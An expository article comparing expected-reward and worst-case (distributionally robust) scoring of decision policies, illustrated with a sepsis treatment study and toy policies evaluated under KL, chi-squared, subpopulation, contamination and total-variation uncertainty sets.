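# Worst-case and expected reward in the evaluation of decision-making models

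## Two ways to score a policy

A decision-making model takes in a situation and returns an action, such as a price for a customer or a drug for a patient. The rule it follows is its policy, whether a person wrote the rule or a program learned it from data. Each decision earns a reward, a number that measures how well the decision turned out. Evaluators usually score a policy by its expected reward, which is the mean reward it earns over one distribution of situations (what can happen and how often). Worst-case evaluation calculates the mean reward for each distribution in a set and uses the lowest as the score.

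The two scores can rank two policies in opposite orders. The choice of score matters most when a policy is used somewhere other than where its data came from, which happens often. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Mandal, 2026) gives the examples of welfare programs designed in some counties and run in others, and treatment rules developed for one patient population and applied to another.

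Septic shock is dangerously low blood pressure caused by an infection. Doctors first treat it with norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure, but the best time to add a second drug, vasopressin, is unsettled. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. Each hour, the policy either starts vasopressin or waits, and its reward combines survival with blood pressure, blood lactate, organ function and norepinephrine dose. They then scored it on the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other American hospitals.

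Those patients differed from the Californian ones. At the onset of shock, 19% of the Californian training group were on a ventilator, compared with 57% at a group of Pennsylvania hospitals. The median dose of norepinephrine was 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in California and 0.26 in a database covering 208 hospitals across the country. In-hospital mortality was 44% in the first group and 28% in the second. The policy still earned an estimated 31 more points of reward than the doctors' own decisions (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). These results come from old records, since the team did not try the policy on new patients. Managers of a hospital outside these databases can rely on the average only as far as their patients and practices resemble those in the study.

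### Expected value and robust value

The nominal distribution, P0, is the distribution of situations and rewards that the available data come from. For the sepsis policy, this is the distribution at the five California hospitals. A test distribution is one that may occur where the policy is used, and the true test distribution is the one that does occur there.

*Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (Blanchet, Si and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways a new market can differ from an old one. Under covariate shift, the mix of people changes, so a group that was rare in the old market may be common in the new one. If the old data included too few members of that group for the policy to learn what suits them, a mistake that barely affected average reward in the old market has a large effect in the new one. Under concept drift, people with the same recorded traits respond differently.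 For example, young, well-educated Americans may store their files in the cloud while the same group in an emerging market prefers flash drives, so a recommendation that sells in one market fails in the other. The two shifts can occur together.

Write π for a policy and P for a distribution. The policy's expected value under P is

V(π, P) = E_P[reward],

where E_P stands for the average over cases that come from P. The ordinary score is V(π, P0). Anyone who uses it to choose a policy for a new place assumes, usually without saying so, that the new place has the distribution P0 as well.

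To drop that assumption the evaluator picks an uncertainty set U, a collection of candidate test distributions. (Some authors call it an ambiguity set.) *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to decisions made over many steps, treats the set as everything plausible in light of the data. The policy's robust value is then

V_rob(π) = inf over P in U of V(π, P).

The symbol "inf" stands for infimum, or greatest lower bound, which is the largest number that none of the values falls below. It is usually just the minimum, but sometimes the values in a set approach a lower limit without reaching it, and then the set has an infimum but no minimum. For example, if U contains every distribution on which a policy succeeds more than 70% of the time, the infimum of the success rate is 70%, although no distribution in U gives exactly that rate.

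*Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Offline Contextual Pricing* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same pair of definitions to policies that set prices, where the reward is the price if the customer buys and zero otherwise. The robust value is attractive because, if U contains the true test distribution (a condition called coverage), the policy's average reward under that distribution is at least V_rob(π). Enlarging U makes coverage more likely but can only lower this guarantee.

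### Policies A and B

Suppose an evaluator has to choose between two policies. Policy A earns 1 with probability 0.9 under the nominal distribution and 0 otherwise. Policy B always earns 0.8, whatever the distribution. Policy A has the higher expected reward under the nominal distribution, 0.9 versus 0.8.

Now suppose A's success rate varies with the place. Under a distribution P on which A succeeds with probability p, its expected value is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. A's robust value is therefore the lowest success rate that U allows, while B's is 0.8 for every U. If U holds distributions with success rates from 0.85 to 0.95, A has a robust value of 0.85 and scores higher than B on both measures. If U extends down to 0.7, A's robust value drops to 0.7, below B's. In general, B has the higher robust value whenever U includes a distribution on which A succeeds less than 80% of the time. Adding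 distributions on which A has a success rate of 0.97 or 0.99 does not raise A's robust value.

The robust ranking compares policies only by their worst-case reward, a form of the statistician Abraham Wald's maximin rule. It doesn't predict which policy will earn more. If A's success rate in the new place is still 0.9, choosing B gives up 0.1 per decision, and if the rate drops to 0.7, choosing A gives up the same amount.

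So far the set has been a range of success rates, which works because A has only two outcomes. For richer problems evaluators need a general way to say how far one distribution lies from another, and many use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each outcome, take the ratio of its probability under the new distribution to its probability under P0, take the logarithm, and average the results using the new distribution's probabilities:

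D(P‖P0) = E_P[log(P / P0)].

The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For A, moving from a success rate of 0.9 to 0.8 gives 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1), about 0.044. Moving to 0.7 gives about 0.154. Unlike an ordinary distance, the measure depends on direction. Moving from 0.8 to 0.9 gives about 0.037. The measure is also infinite if any outcome is possible under P but impossible under P0.

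An uncertainty set built this way contains every distribution whose KL divergence from P0 is at most a radius δ. Blanchet et al. and Xu et al. both define their sets this way. In the example, the two policies tie at a radius of about 0.044, and B scores higher at any larger radius.

### Worst outcomes, worst distributions and sampling error

A policy's robust value is its lowest average reward across the candidate distributions, which is a milder "worst case" than its worst single outcome. Each average depends on how often the policy fails, whereas A's worst single outcome is 0 whether it fails one time in ten or one time in a million. A's success rates range from 0.7 to 0.95, so its robust value is 0.7, even though it sometimes earns nothing under every distribution in the set.

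Both ideas have a long history in the mathematics of planning. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) credit Allen Soyster with proposing in 1973 that planners guard against the worst single value of whatever they do not know. They add that this can be too cautious in practice because it treats every possible value alike. Planning for the worst distribution goes back further, to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

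Blanchet and colleagues show that the worst distribution in a KL set reweights the cases in P0 by a factor that falls exponentially as the reward rises, so bad cases become more common and good ones rarer. At the radius of 0.044, A's failures rise from 10 in 100 to 20 in 100. The expected reward under the worst distribution equals the reward of the worst single outcome only when the set is wide enough for that distribution to put all its probability on the lowest reward.

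Sampling error is a separate problem. An evaluator who tests A on 100 cases from P0 will usually see a success rate between 0.84 and 0.96. With 10,000 cases, the range narrows to between 0.894 and 0.906. But more cases from P0 only bring the estimate closer to 0.9. If A succeeds 70% of the time in the new place, the estimate is still wrong by about 0.2, and the narrow range does not reflect this error.

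The two scores could easily be confused in the sepsis study. On 628 Californian patients whom the team had kept out of training, the policy's estimated advantage over the doctors was 15, with a confidence interval from −48 to 129. The interval is wide because this sample gives an imprecise estimate. The lower end is not a pessimistic forecast for other hospitals, since these patients came from the same five hospitals as the training data. A worst-case score for other hospitals would need a set of distributions describing how those hospitals might differ.

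The lowest score from testing a policy under several conditions is a sampled minimum, which may be higher than the policy's worst-case score, the infimum over all the conditions in the set. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that evaluators who test only some of the relevant conditions say so and limit any claim of robustness to the conditions they tested.

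### Evaluating a policy and training one

Computing V_rob(π) for a policy that already exists is robust evaluation. Robust training uses the same quantity as a target and searches a class of policies for the one whose robust value is highest:

max over π of [inf over P in U of V(π, P)].

*Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2022) lists evaluation and learning as separate tasks. Evaluation estimates the worst-case value of a given policy at a given radius, while learning finds a policy whose worst-case value is close to the best available. With A and B and a set that reaches down to 0.7, evaluation returns 0.7 for A and 0.8 for B, and learning returns B.

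A policy can be evaluated regardless of how it was produced. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) focus on evaluation for this reason in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*. They score a fixed prediction model by its average loss on the worst-off part of the population above a chosen size, say 20%, and their method works however the model was trained. An earlier procedure for training against the same worst case had to solve an optimization problem with n² variables at every step, where n is the number of data points, which often requires too much computation to be practical.

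The distinction also affects how to read experiments. Much of the literature, including Mandal's paper, trains policies for the worst case and checks whether they do better than ordinary ones after a shift. A good result is evidence for the training method, but it bears less directly on whether the robust value is a good way to compare policies others have already built.

The phrase "doubly robust", which appears in several of these titles, can confuse newcomers. It describes an estimator that still converges on the right answer when one of the two statistical models behind it is wrong. As Blanchet and colleagues point out, this protects against estimation errors within one environment, not against a change of environment.

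The other habit, common in papers on prediction, is to count losses, where lower is better, instead of rewards. The worst case is then the highest expected loss, written as a supremum, or least upper bound: sup over P in U of E_P[loss]. Both Li and colleagues and Kuhn and colleagues do this. If the loss is 1 minus the reward, A's expected loss is 0.1 under P0 and B's is 0.2. Over a set that reaches down to a success rate of 0.7, their worst-case losses are 0.3 and 0.2. The policies rank the same as they do by reward.

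### The size of the set

The definitions leave the choice of U open, and in the example that choice determines which policy scores higher. A has the higher robust value with a KL set of radius 0.03, but B does with a radius of 0.05. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) calls the choice of size a critical question for robust methods in general. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, writes that a worst case which leaves out the actual shift "provides false comfort". But a set wide enough to leave nothing out would give A a robust value of 0 regardless of the data. Before a hospital can put a worst-case score on the sepsis policy, then, somebody has to judge how different its patients and its care might be from those in California.

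## What the guarantee promises and how it weakens

Coverage makes the robust value a guarantee, and enlarging the set can never raise that value. These two facts, which create the trade-off, follow directly from the definition of an infimum and hold for any set and any policy. How fast the guarantee drops as the set grows depends on the kind of set, and an exact formula for the drop is known for sets based on KL divergence.

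### Coverage and monotonicity

Write P* for the true test distribution and suppose that U contains it. Then V(π, P*) is one of the values whose infimum is V_rob(π). An infimum is never above any value in its collection, so

V(π, P*) ≥ V_rob(π).

The proof assumes only that U contains P*, regardless of how the evaluator chose U, how the policy was produced or how far P* lies from P0. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* gives the same result for costs, where the worst-case cost is an upper bound, and extends it to sets that contain P* only with some probability. If a statistical method produces a set that contains P* 95% of the time, the guarantee holds at least 95% of the time.

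Now take two sets, with U1 inside U2. The robust value over U2 is a lower bound on the policy's value under every distribution in U2, which includes every distribution in U1. It is therefore a lower bound for U1 as well, and it cannot exceed the greatest such bound, which is the robust value over U1:

inf over P in U2 of V(π, P) ≤ inf over P in U1 of V(π, P).

The two are equal when the extra distributions in U2 include nothing worse for the policy than U1 already did.

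Qi and Liao (2020), in *Robust Batch Policy Learning in Markov Decision Processes*, use sets of distributions whose size depends on a constant c between 0 and 1. At c = 0 the set contains a single distribution, so the robust value is the ordinary average. At c = 1 it contains every distribution over the situations a policy can meet. Qi and Liao assume that every policy can end up in the worst of these situations, so at c = 1 all policies get the same score and the evaluator has no basis for choosing among them.

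A worst-case guarantee is vacuous when it is true but too weak to be useful. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* gives an example in which a company must place one hub to serve its customers, and its cost is the average squared distance from the hub to a customer. If the guarantee must cover every distribution over the possible customer locations, the best robust location for the hub is the center of the area, wherever the data suggest the customers are. The guaranteed cost is then the squared distance from the center to the farthest location, which the company could have measured on a map without collecting any data. The paper argues that modern machine learning makes vacuous guarantees common. Many predictors are accurate in practice, but the error bounds that anyone can prove for them are far larger than their usual errors. A set of distributions wide enough to respect the proven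 bound is therefore too wide to give a useful guarantee.

The gap is V(π, P*) minus V_rob(π). Coverage makes it zero or positive, and enlarging the set can't shrink it, because V(π, P*) stays the same while the robust value can only fall or stay the same. A large gap does not reduce what a policy earns. Policy A from the earlier example earns 0.9 per decision where it succeeds 90% of the time, whether its robust value is 0.85 or 0.3. Reward is lost when a low robust value leads an evaluator to choose a different policy that earns less.

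### When the true distribution lies outside the set

If coverage fails, the policy can earn less than its robust value, but only by a limited amount when rewards have a known range. The limit uses the total variation distance, TV(P, P*), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and M. Then

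V(π, P*) ≥ V_rob(π) − M × TV(P*, U),

where TV(P*, U) is the distance from P* to the closest distribution in the set.

The proof compares the policy's average reward under P*, V(π, P*), with its average reward under any P in U, V(π, P). Each case that is more probable under P increases the difference V(π, P) − V(π, P*) by its reward times the extra probability, which is at most M times the extra probability. The other cases add nothing or subtract. The extra probabilities sum to TV(P, P*), so the difference is at most M × TV(P, P*). Since V(π, P) is at least V_rob(π), V(π, P*) is at least V_rob(π) − M × TV(P, P*). This holds for every P in U, and the P closest to P* gives the best bound.

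For policy A, the bound can be exact. If the set covers success rates from 0.85 to 0.95 and the true rate is 0.8, the closest member of the set is 0.05 away, and the bound is 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.8. In general, the bound corresponds to a shift that moves probability from the best outcomes to the worst, which Kuhn and colleagues show is how the worst distribution within a given total variation distance arises.

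The bound is most useful where KL divergence breaks down. Suppose 95% of the cases in a new hospital follow P0 and the other 5% are patients of a kind that P0 does not include at all. The KL divergence from P0 is infinite, so no KL set covers the new hospital, however large its radius. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, call this the main limitation of KL divergence. The total variation distance is only 0.05. A policy that averages 0.9 under P0, with rewards between 0 and 1, must therefore average at least 0.85 in the new hospital. (The exact minimum is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855.)

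To use this bound, an evaluator has to know something about the distance, as with coverage. The bound also falls at the same rate for every policy, M per unit of distance. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* describes an alternative called satisficing, in which the planner chooses a target instead of a radius. The planner sets the target for the case where the prediction is right, then looks for the decision whose results worsen most slowly as the truth moves farther from the prediction. The resulting guarantee weakens with distance but holds at every distance. However, the paper proves that under fairly mild convexity conditions, there is always a satisficing decision that ordinary robust training would also have chosen at some radius.

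### The worst distribution in a KL set

A KL set of radius δ holds infinitely many distributions, so nobody can find its worst member by trying them all. A formula with a single unknown number, α, gives the answer instead:

V_rob(π) = sup over α ≥ 0 of { −α log E_P0[exp(−reward/α)] − αδ }.

Mathematicians call this the dual of the original problem. It uses an average over P0, which an evaluator can estimate from existing data without simulating any other distribution.

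The expression exp(−reward/α) gives each case a weight, which is 1 when the reward is zero and smaller when the reward is higher. The number α, measured in the same units as the reward, controls how quickly the weights fall. Taking the logarithm of the average weight and multiplying by −α converts it back into an amount of reward. The result, −α log E_P0[exp(−reward/α)], is a kind of average that leans toward the low rewards. It is close to the ordinary mean when α is large and close to the lowest reward when α is small. The last term subtracts αδ to account for the radius δ. Raising α therefore increases both the average and the amount subtracted, and the robust value is the highest result that any α can produce. At α = 0, Blanchet and colleagues define the expression as the lowest reward possible under P0.

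The formula comes from a single inequality. For a positive α, make a new distribution Pα by multiplying the probability of each case under P0 by exp(−reward/α), then dividing by W(α) = E_P0[exp(−reward/α)] so that the probabilities add up to 1. KL divergence is never negative, so for any distribution P,

0 ≤ D(P‖Pα) = D(P‖P0) + V(π, P)/α + log W(α).

Rearranging gives

V(π, P) ≥ −α log W(α) − α D(P‖P0).

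For every P in the set, D(P‖P0) is at most δ, so V(π, P) is at least −α log W(α) − αδ. Any positive α, even a guessed one, therefore gives a valid guarantee, and the α that maximizes this bound gives the tightest one. The inequality becomes an equality when P is Pα and D(Pα‖P0) = δ, in which case Pα is the worst distribution in the set.

For example, policy A ties with policy B at radius δ = 0.0444, where the best α for policy A is about 1.233. The weight is then 1 for a failure and exp(−1/1.233), or 4/9, for a success. Under P0, failures have probability 0.1 and successes 0.9, so the weighted amounts are 0.1 and 0.4. Dividing by their sum, 0.5, gives a worst distribution with 20% failures and 80% successes. In the formula, −1.233 × log 0.5 is 0.855, and subtracting αδ, which is 1.233 × 0.0444 or 0.055, leaves a robust value of 0.8. Using α = 1 would have given 0.797 and α = 2 would have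 given 0.785, which are both valid guarantees but slightly too low.

For rewards between 0 and 1, *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* shows that the best α is at most 1/δ and, under mild assumptions, unique. The limit is 1/δ because any larger α would make the penalty αδ exceed 1, the maximum reward. The expression has a single peak, so a computer can quickly search the values up to 1/δ.

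The reweighting depends only on a case's reward, so two patients with the same reward get the same factor, whatever their age or blood pressure. This makes the worst distribution easy to compute, but the guaranteed reward can then be far from the actual reward when the real shift has little to do with reward.

### Policy A as the radius grows

Policy A has only two rewards, so its worst distribution depends only on its success rate. To find the robust value at radius δ, solve

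p ln(p/0.9) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.1) = δ

for the p below 0.9. The table gives the solutions, along with an approximation for small radii that the next part explains.

| Radius δ | Robust value of A | Failures per 100 in the worst distribution | Small-radius approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 10 | 0.900 |
| 0.01 | 0.855 | 14.5 | 0.858 |
| 0.044 | 0.800 | 20 | 0.811 |
| 0.1 | 0.743 | 26 | 0.766 |
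| 0.5 | 0.505 | 50 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.311 | 69 | 0.476 |
| 2.30 | 0 | 100 | 0.256 |

The guarantee reaches zero at δ = ln 10, about 2.30, because the set then includes a distribution on which A always fails. That distribution has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.1) from P0. For any policy, the guarantee becomes vacuous once the radius δ reaches ln(1/p), where p is the probability of the lowest possible reward under P0. If A failed once in a thousand cases instead of once in ten, that radius would be ln 1000, about 6.9.

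The guarantee falls fastest when the radius δ is small. The first 0.01 of radius lowers it by 0.045, while another 0.01 at δ = 1 lowers it by about 0.003. This pattern follows from the dual formula. For a fixed α, the expression in braces is a straight line in δ with slope −α. The robust value at each δ is the height of the highest line there, so it is a convex function of δ and its decline never gets steeper as δ grows. Its slope at any point is minus the best α there. For policy A, the best α is about 2.4 at δ = 0.01, 0.88 at δ = 0.1 and 0.33 at δ = 1.

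The robust value is convex in the radius for any convex measure of distance, not only KL divergence. Suppose one distribution is within δ1 of P0 and another is within δ2. A half-and-half mixture of the two is then within the average of δ1 and δ2, and the policy's value under the mixture is the average of its values under the two distributions. So the robust value at the average radius is no higher than the average of the robust values at δ1 and δ2. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note the equivalent fact for costs, where the worst-case curve rises with the radius and is concave.

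Policy B's curve is flat, and A's crosses it at 0.044. Namkoong and colleagues ask the evaluator to choose the lowest acceptable performance instead of the size of the shift. They then calculate the smallest KL shift that pushes the policy below that threshold, which they call the policy's stability. With a threshold of 0.8, A's stability is 0.044, the shift at which the curves cross. They argue that engineers and managers usually have a view on how much money or accuracy they can accept losing, but few have an intuition for how large a KL divergence of 0.044 is.

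The connection with chance, which Namkoong and colleagues also discuss, may help in judging the size of a divergence. Suppose nothing has shifted and A still succeeds 90% of the time. The probability that it succeeds in 80 or fewer of 100 cases by chance is at most exp(−100 × 0.0444), or about 1.2%. With 1,000 cases, the probability of doing as badly is at most exp(−44), which is practically zero. Chance alone could therefore easily produce a divergence of 0.044 in a sample of 20 cases, but would almost never do so in a sample of 1,000.

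Blanchet and colleagues plot the robust value of the best available policy at each radius, and compare the drop from its value at δ = 0 to an insurance premium. If the only choices are A and B, this best value falls from 0.9 to 0.8 by a radius of 0.044 and then stays there, because B is the better policy from that point on. The drop is never more than 0.1, and a firm using B gives up that full amount if the new market turns out just like the old one. In an unchanged market, a firm using a less steady policy than B gives up less than the full drop, because the policy earns more there than under its worst distribution.

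### The guarantee at small radii

Close to δ = 0, the robust value depends on just two features of the rewards under P0, their mean and their variance:

V_rob(π) ≈ mean − √(2δ × variance).

Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, derives this from the exponential reweighting. When β = 1/α is small, the factors exp(−β × reward) are all close to 1. Reweighting P0 by them lowers the mean reward by about β × variance and gives a distribution whose KL divergence from P0 is about β² × variance/2. Setting that divergence equal to δ gives β = √(2δ/variance), so the mean drops by about √(2δ × variance), as in the formula.

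The fall in the guarantee grows with the square root of the radius because a small change of size x in the mean reward requires a divergence of about x²/(2 × variance). Halving the change therefore divides the divergence by four. Dividing the radius by 100 divides the fall in the guarantee by only 10, so even a tiny radius lowers the guarantee more than a cautious evaluator might expect. At δ = 0.0001, policy A's guarantee already falls by about 0.004.

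Policy A's rewards have a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The table shows that the approximation is good at δ = 0.01, poor from about 0.1 onward, and always too high. Lam's next term explains the error. It equals one third of δ times the third cumulant of the rewards divided by their variance. The third cumulant measures how lopsided a distribution is, and it is negative when the rare outcomes are the bad ones. For A the term is −0.27δ, and adding it gives 0.855 at δ = 0.01, which matches the exact value to three decimal places, and 0.739 at δ = 0.1, where the exact value is 0.743. Without it, an evaluator would think that A stays ahead of B up to a radius of 0.056, when the true limit is 0.044. Policies that usually do well and occasionally fail badly have this kind of lopsided reward, so the simple formula overestimates their worst-case reward, which is more dangerous than underestimating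 it.

The formula is exact at every radius when rewards follow a normal distribution. Kuhn and colleagues prove the version for losses, in which the worst distribution is also normal, with the same variance and a worse mean. Normal rewards have no lowest value, though, so the guarantee falls without limit as the radius grows.

Two policies with the same mean can therefore have quite different robust values. A policy C that earns 1 in half of all cases and 0.8 in the other half has a mean of 0.9, like A, but a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.3, so its guarantee at first falls a third as fast as A's. At the radius where A's guarantee has dropped to 0.8, C's is still 0.87. Gotoh and colleagues use this initial rate of fall to measure how fragile a decision is. For KL divergence and similar measures, the rate is proportional to the standard deviation. They complain that researchers in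 robust optimization seldom measure robustness, and suggest plotting it against average performance so that a planner can see how much of one is lost for each gain in the other.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL*, use the formula as a shortcut in problems with many steps, replacing the search for a worst-case distribution with a penalty on the standard deviation. They argue that small radii matter most in practice because training data normally represent the environment where the policy will run reasonably well. But a radius has to be large enough to cover every difference between the training and deployment environments, including those that don't affect reward.

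### Covering a shift that does no harm

Suppose a shop records whether each customer ordered by phone, and half did. Policy A succeeds with 90% of phone customers and 90% of the others, so its reward doesn't depend on how customers order. In a new market, 90% of customers order by phone, and nothing else changes. Policy A's true value there is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9, the same as before.

The KL divergence of the new market from the old is

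0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.368.

A KL set needs a radius of at least 0.368 to contain the new market. At that radius the coverage proof applies, and the guarantee for A is about 0.57. The guarantee holds, but it is 0.33 below the 0.9 that A earns in the new market. Even an evaluator who guesses the size of the shift exactly will therefore choose B, with its steady 0.8, if they rank by robust value, and will lose 0.1 per decision.

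The worst distribution in this set is very different from the new market. The reweighting depends only on reward, which is unrelated to the phone feature, so the share of phone customers stays at 50% while failures rise from 10 to 43 in 100. A KL set has one radius for all kinds of difference. The evaluator increased the radius to allow for a change in how customers order, but the worst distribution differs from the original only in that A fails more often, by as much as the radius allows.

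The radius also doesn't reflect how harmful a shift is. If A instead succeeds with 80% of phone customers and all of the others, its average in the old market is still 0.9, but the shift now lowers it to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82. The required radius is still 0.368 and the guarantee is still 0.57.

The problem gets worse as each record includes more features. The divergences of independent features add up, so if seven independent features each shift from 50% to 90%, the set needs a radius of 7 × 0.368, or about 2.58, to cover the shifts. That exceeds ln 10, so A's guarantee is zero. Real datasets often have dozens of features. In the sepsis study, the difference in ventilator use between California (19%) and Pennsylvania (57%) has a KL divergence of about 0.35. The divergence between two full distributions is at least as large as the divergence on any single feature, so a KL set around the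 Californian data needs a radius of at least 0.35 to cover Pennsylvania, before accounting for differences in age, drug dose or care. That radius alone would lower the guarantee to about 0.58 for a policy with A's rewards.

Coverage is enough to make a guarantee true, but it is not necessary. A set of radius 0.01 excludes the new phone-ordering market, yet its guarantee of 0.855 holds there because A earns 0.9. The evaluator cannot prove this from the distance between the two markets. The closest distribution in the small set has about 57% phone customers, which is a total variation distance of 0.33 from the true 90%. The bound for failed coverage therefore gives 0.855 − 0.33, or about 0.53, which is lower than the guarantee from the large set. Both calculations assume that the entire shift toward phone customers could turn into failures.

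The evaluator needs information about the kind of shift, and some of it is often easy to get. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2024) point out in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* that a firm can usually observe who its new customers are before it sees how they respond. It can then reweight its old records to match the new mix of customers and apply the worst case only to the responses, which it cannot yet observe. They call it a "waste" to let the radius cover distributions that cannot occur. In the phone example, reweighting the old records gives A an estimated value of 0.9. If the evaluator also allows the responses within each group of customers to shift by a KL divergence of 0.01, A's guarantee is 0.855, and A ranks above B.

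## How the shape of the set changes the guarantee

Evaluators can build an uncertainty set by reweighting old cases, adding new ones, moving cases a short distance or listing whole environments. Each kind of set has a different worst distribution, so two sets that both cover the true shift can give the same policy very different guarantees. In the phone-ordering example, the KL set that covers the new market gives policy A a guarantee of 0.57, while a set made of large subpopulations covers the same market and gives a guarantee of 0.82.

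### Reweighting old cases

KL divergence is one of the φ-divergences (or f-divergences), which compare two distributions case by case. For each case, take the ratio of its probability under P to its probability under P0. Then apply a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0 and average the results under P0:

D_φ(P‖P0) = E_P0[φ(P/P0)].

*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives φ(t) = t log t for KL divergence and φ(t) = (t − 1)² for χ² divergence as two prominent examples.

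The χ² divergence gives an especially simple guarantee. Kuhn and colleagues show that the divergence is at least the squared change in the mean of any quantity, divided by its variance under P0. Within a χ² radius of δ, the mean reward can therefore fall by at most √(δ × variance). For policy A, whose rewards have a variance of 0.09, the robust value is exactly 0.9 − 0.3√δ. It falls to B's 0.8 at a radius of 0.111 and to zero at a radius of 9. The corresponding KL radii are 0.044 and 2.30, so a radius is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also names the divergence.

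*Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2019) sorts φ-divergences by how the worst distribution may change the probabilities of individual cases. It may "suppress" a case that occurs under P0 by giving it zero probability, or "pop" a case that never occurs under P0 by giving it a positive one. KL and χ² sets can suppress cases but cannot pop them. The reversed KL divergence, D(P0‖P), can pop cases but cannot suppress them. Under it, A's successes can become rare but never disappear, and its robust value stays above zero at every radius. Much of the literature rules out new cases by assumption, even for divergences that would admit them.

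Reweighting has another weakness when rewards are only 0 or 1. A policy's guarantee over a KL set then depends only on its success rate. The policy with the higher average reward therefore also has the higher robust value, unless both robust values are zero, so the worst-case score adds nothing to the ranking. In *Factored DRO*, Mu, Chandak and colleagues (2022) observed the same problem in training, where robust methods with binary rewards can return the same policy as ordinary training.

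### The worst-off share of a population

A distribution Q is a subpopulation of share a if P0 is a mixture of Q, with weight a, and another distribution. A subpopulation set contains every Q whose share is at least α. In other words, no case can be more than 1/α times as probable under Q as under P0.

The worst distribution fills the share α with the lowest rewards available and drops everyone else. The robust value is then the average reward over the worst α-fraction of cases, a quantity that people in finance call the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. It also has a dual with one unknown number, which Li and colleagues give for losses. For rewards it is

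CVaR_α = sup over η of { η − E_P0[max(η − reward, 0)]/α }.

The best η is the reward at the edge of the worst α-fraction.

Out of 100 cases, policy A fails in 10. The worst 50 cases average 0.8, because they consist of those 10 failures and 40 successes. The worst 20 average 0.5, and the worst 10 average 0. A's robust value is 1 − 0.1/α for any α of at least 0.1.

To check coverage, the evaluator finds the case whose probability grows by the largest factor. In the phone example, phone customers go from 50% to 90% of the market, a factor of 1.8. A set with α = 1/1.8, or about 0.56, covers this change and guarantees 0.82 for A. In the sepsis study, ventilators were three times as common among the Pennsylvania patients as among the Californian ones. Covering that change alone requires α = 1/3, which guarantees 0.7 for a policy with A's rewards, compared with 0.58 for the KL set.

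The subpopulation set gives a higher guarantee here because it caps the largest ratio, while KL divergence averages the logarithms of the ratios. Every subpopulation of share 0.5 lies within a KL radius of ln 2, about 0.69, but the KL set of that radius also contains distributions that make A's failures almost six times as common. A's guarantee is therefore 0.42 over the KL set, compared with 0.8 over the subpopulation set. The subpopulation set loses this advantage when many features shift at once. If seven independent features each go from 50% to 90%, some cases become 1.8⁷, or about 61, times as common, and A's guarantee is zero.

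All these numbers are based on groups that can be defined by outcomes, so "the customers on whom A fails" counts as a subpopulation. Nobody could identify those customers in advance, and a new market is unlikely to consist only of them. Li and colleagues instead let the evaluator choose a list of attributes, Z, such as age and race. They estimate the policy's average result for each value of Z and take the worst α-fraction of those averages. If Z is how customers order, and A succeeds with 90% of both phone customers and the others, A's robust value is 0.9 for every α. If A succeeds with 80% of phone customers and all of the others, its robust value is 0.8 for every α up to 0.5.

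The attributes can be combined, which matters because problems often appear only in groups defined by several of them. Li and colleagues examined a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and found that its errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either one separately. To protect patients of every race aged 50 or older, they suggest setting α to the share of the smallest such group, which is 5% in the warfarin data. The milder score relies on the assumption that the average result for each value of Z stays the same in the new place.

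### Adding new cases

Suppose that a fraction 1 − ε of the cases in a new place follow P0 and the other ε can be anything at all. Statisticians call this contamination and trace it to Peter Huber's work in 1964. The worst distribution gives every contaminated case the lowest possible reward, so

V_rob(π) = (1 − ε) × V(π, P0) + ε × lowest possible reward.

For A this is 0.9(1 − ε), or 0.81 when ε is 0.1. The same calculation gives the minimum of 0.855 for a hospital where 5% of patients are of an unseen kind.

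A total variation set of radius ε contains the contamination set and other distributions as well. In *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) describe its worst distribution as one that deletes the best ε of the cases and puts the same amount of probability on the worst possible outcome. Deletion alone gives the subpopulation set with α = 1 − ε. When ε is 0.1, A's robust value is 0.889 with deletion alone, 0.81 with contamination and 0.8 with total variation.

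| Set | How the worst distribution treats A | A's robust value | Equals B's 0.8 at | Reaches 0 at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, radius δ | Makes failures more common | No simple formula | δ = 0.044 | δ = 2.30 |
| χ², radius δ | Makes failures more common | 0.9 − 0.3√δ | δ = 0.111 | δ = 9 |
| Subpopulations of share α or more | Drops successes | 1 − 0.1/α | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 |
| Contamination, fraction ε | Adds failures | 0.9(1 − ε) | ε = 0.111 | ε = 1 |
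| Total variation, radius ε | Replaces successes with failures | 0.9 − ε | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.9 |

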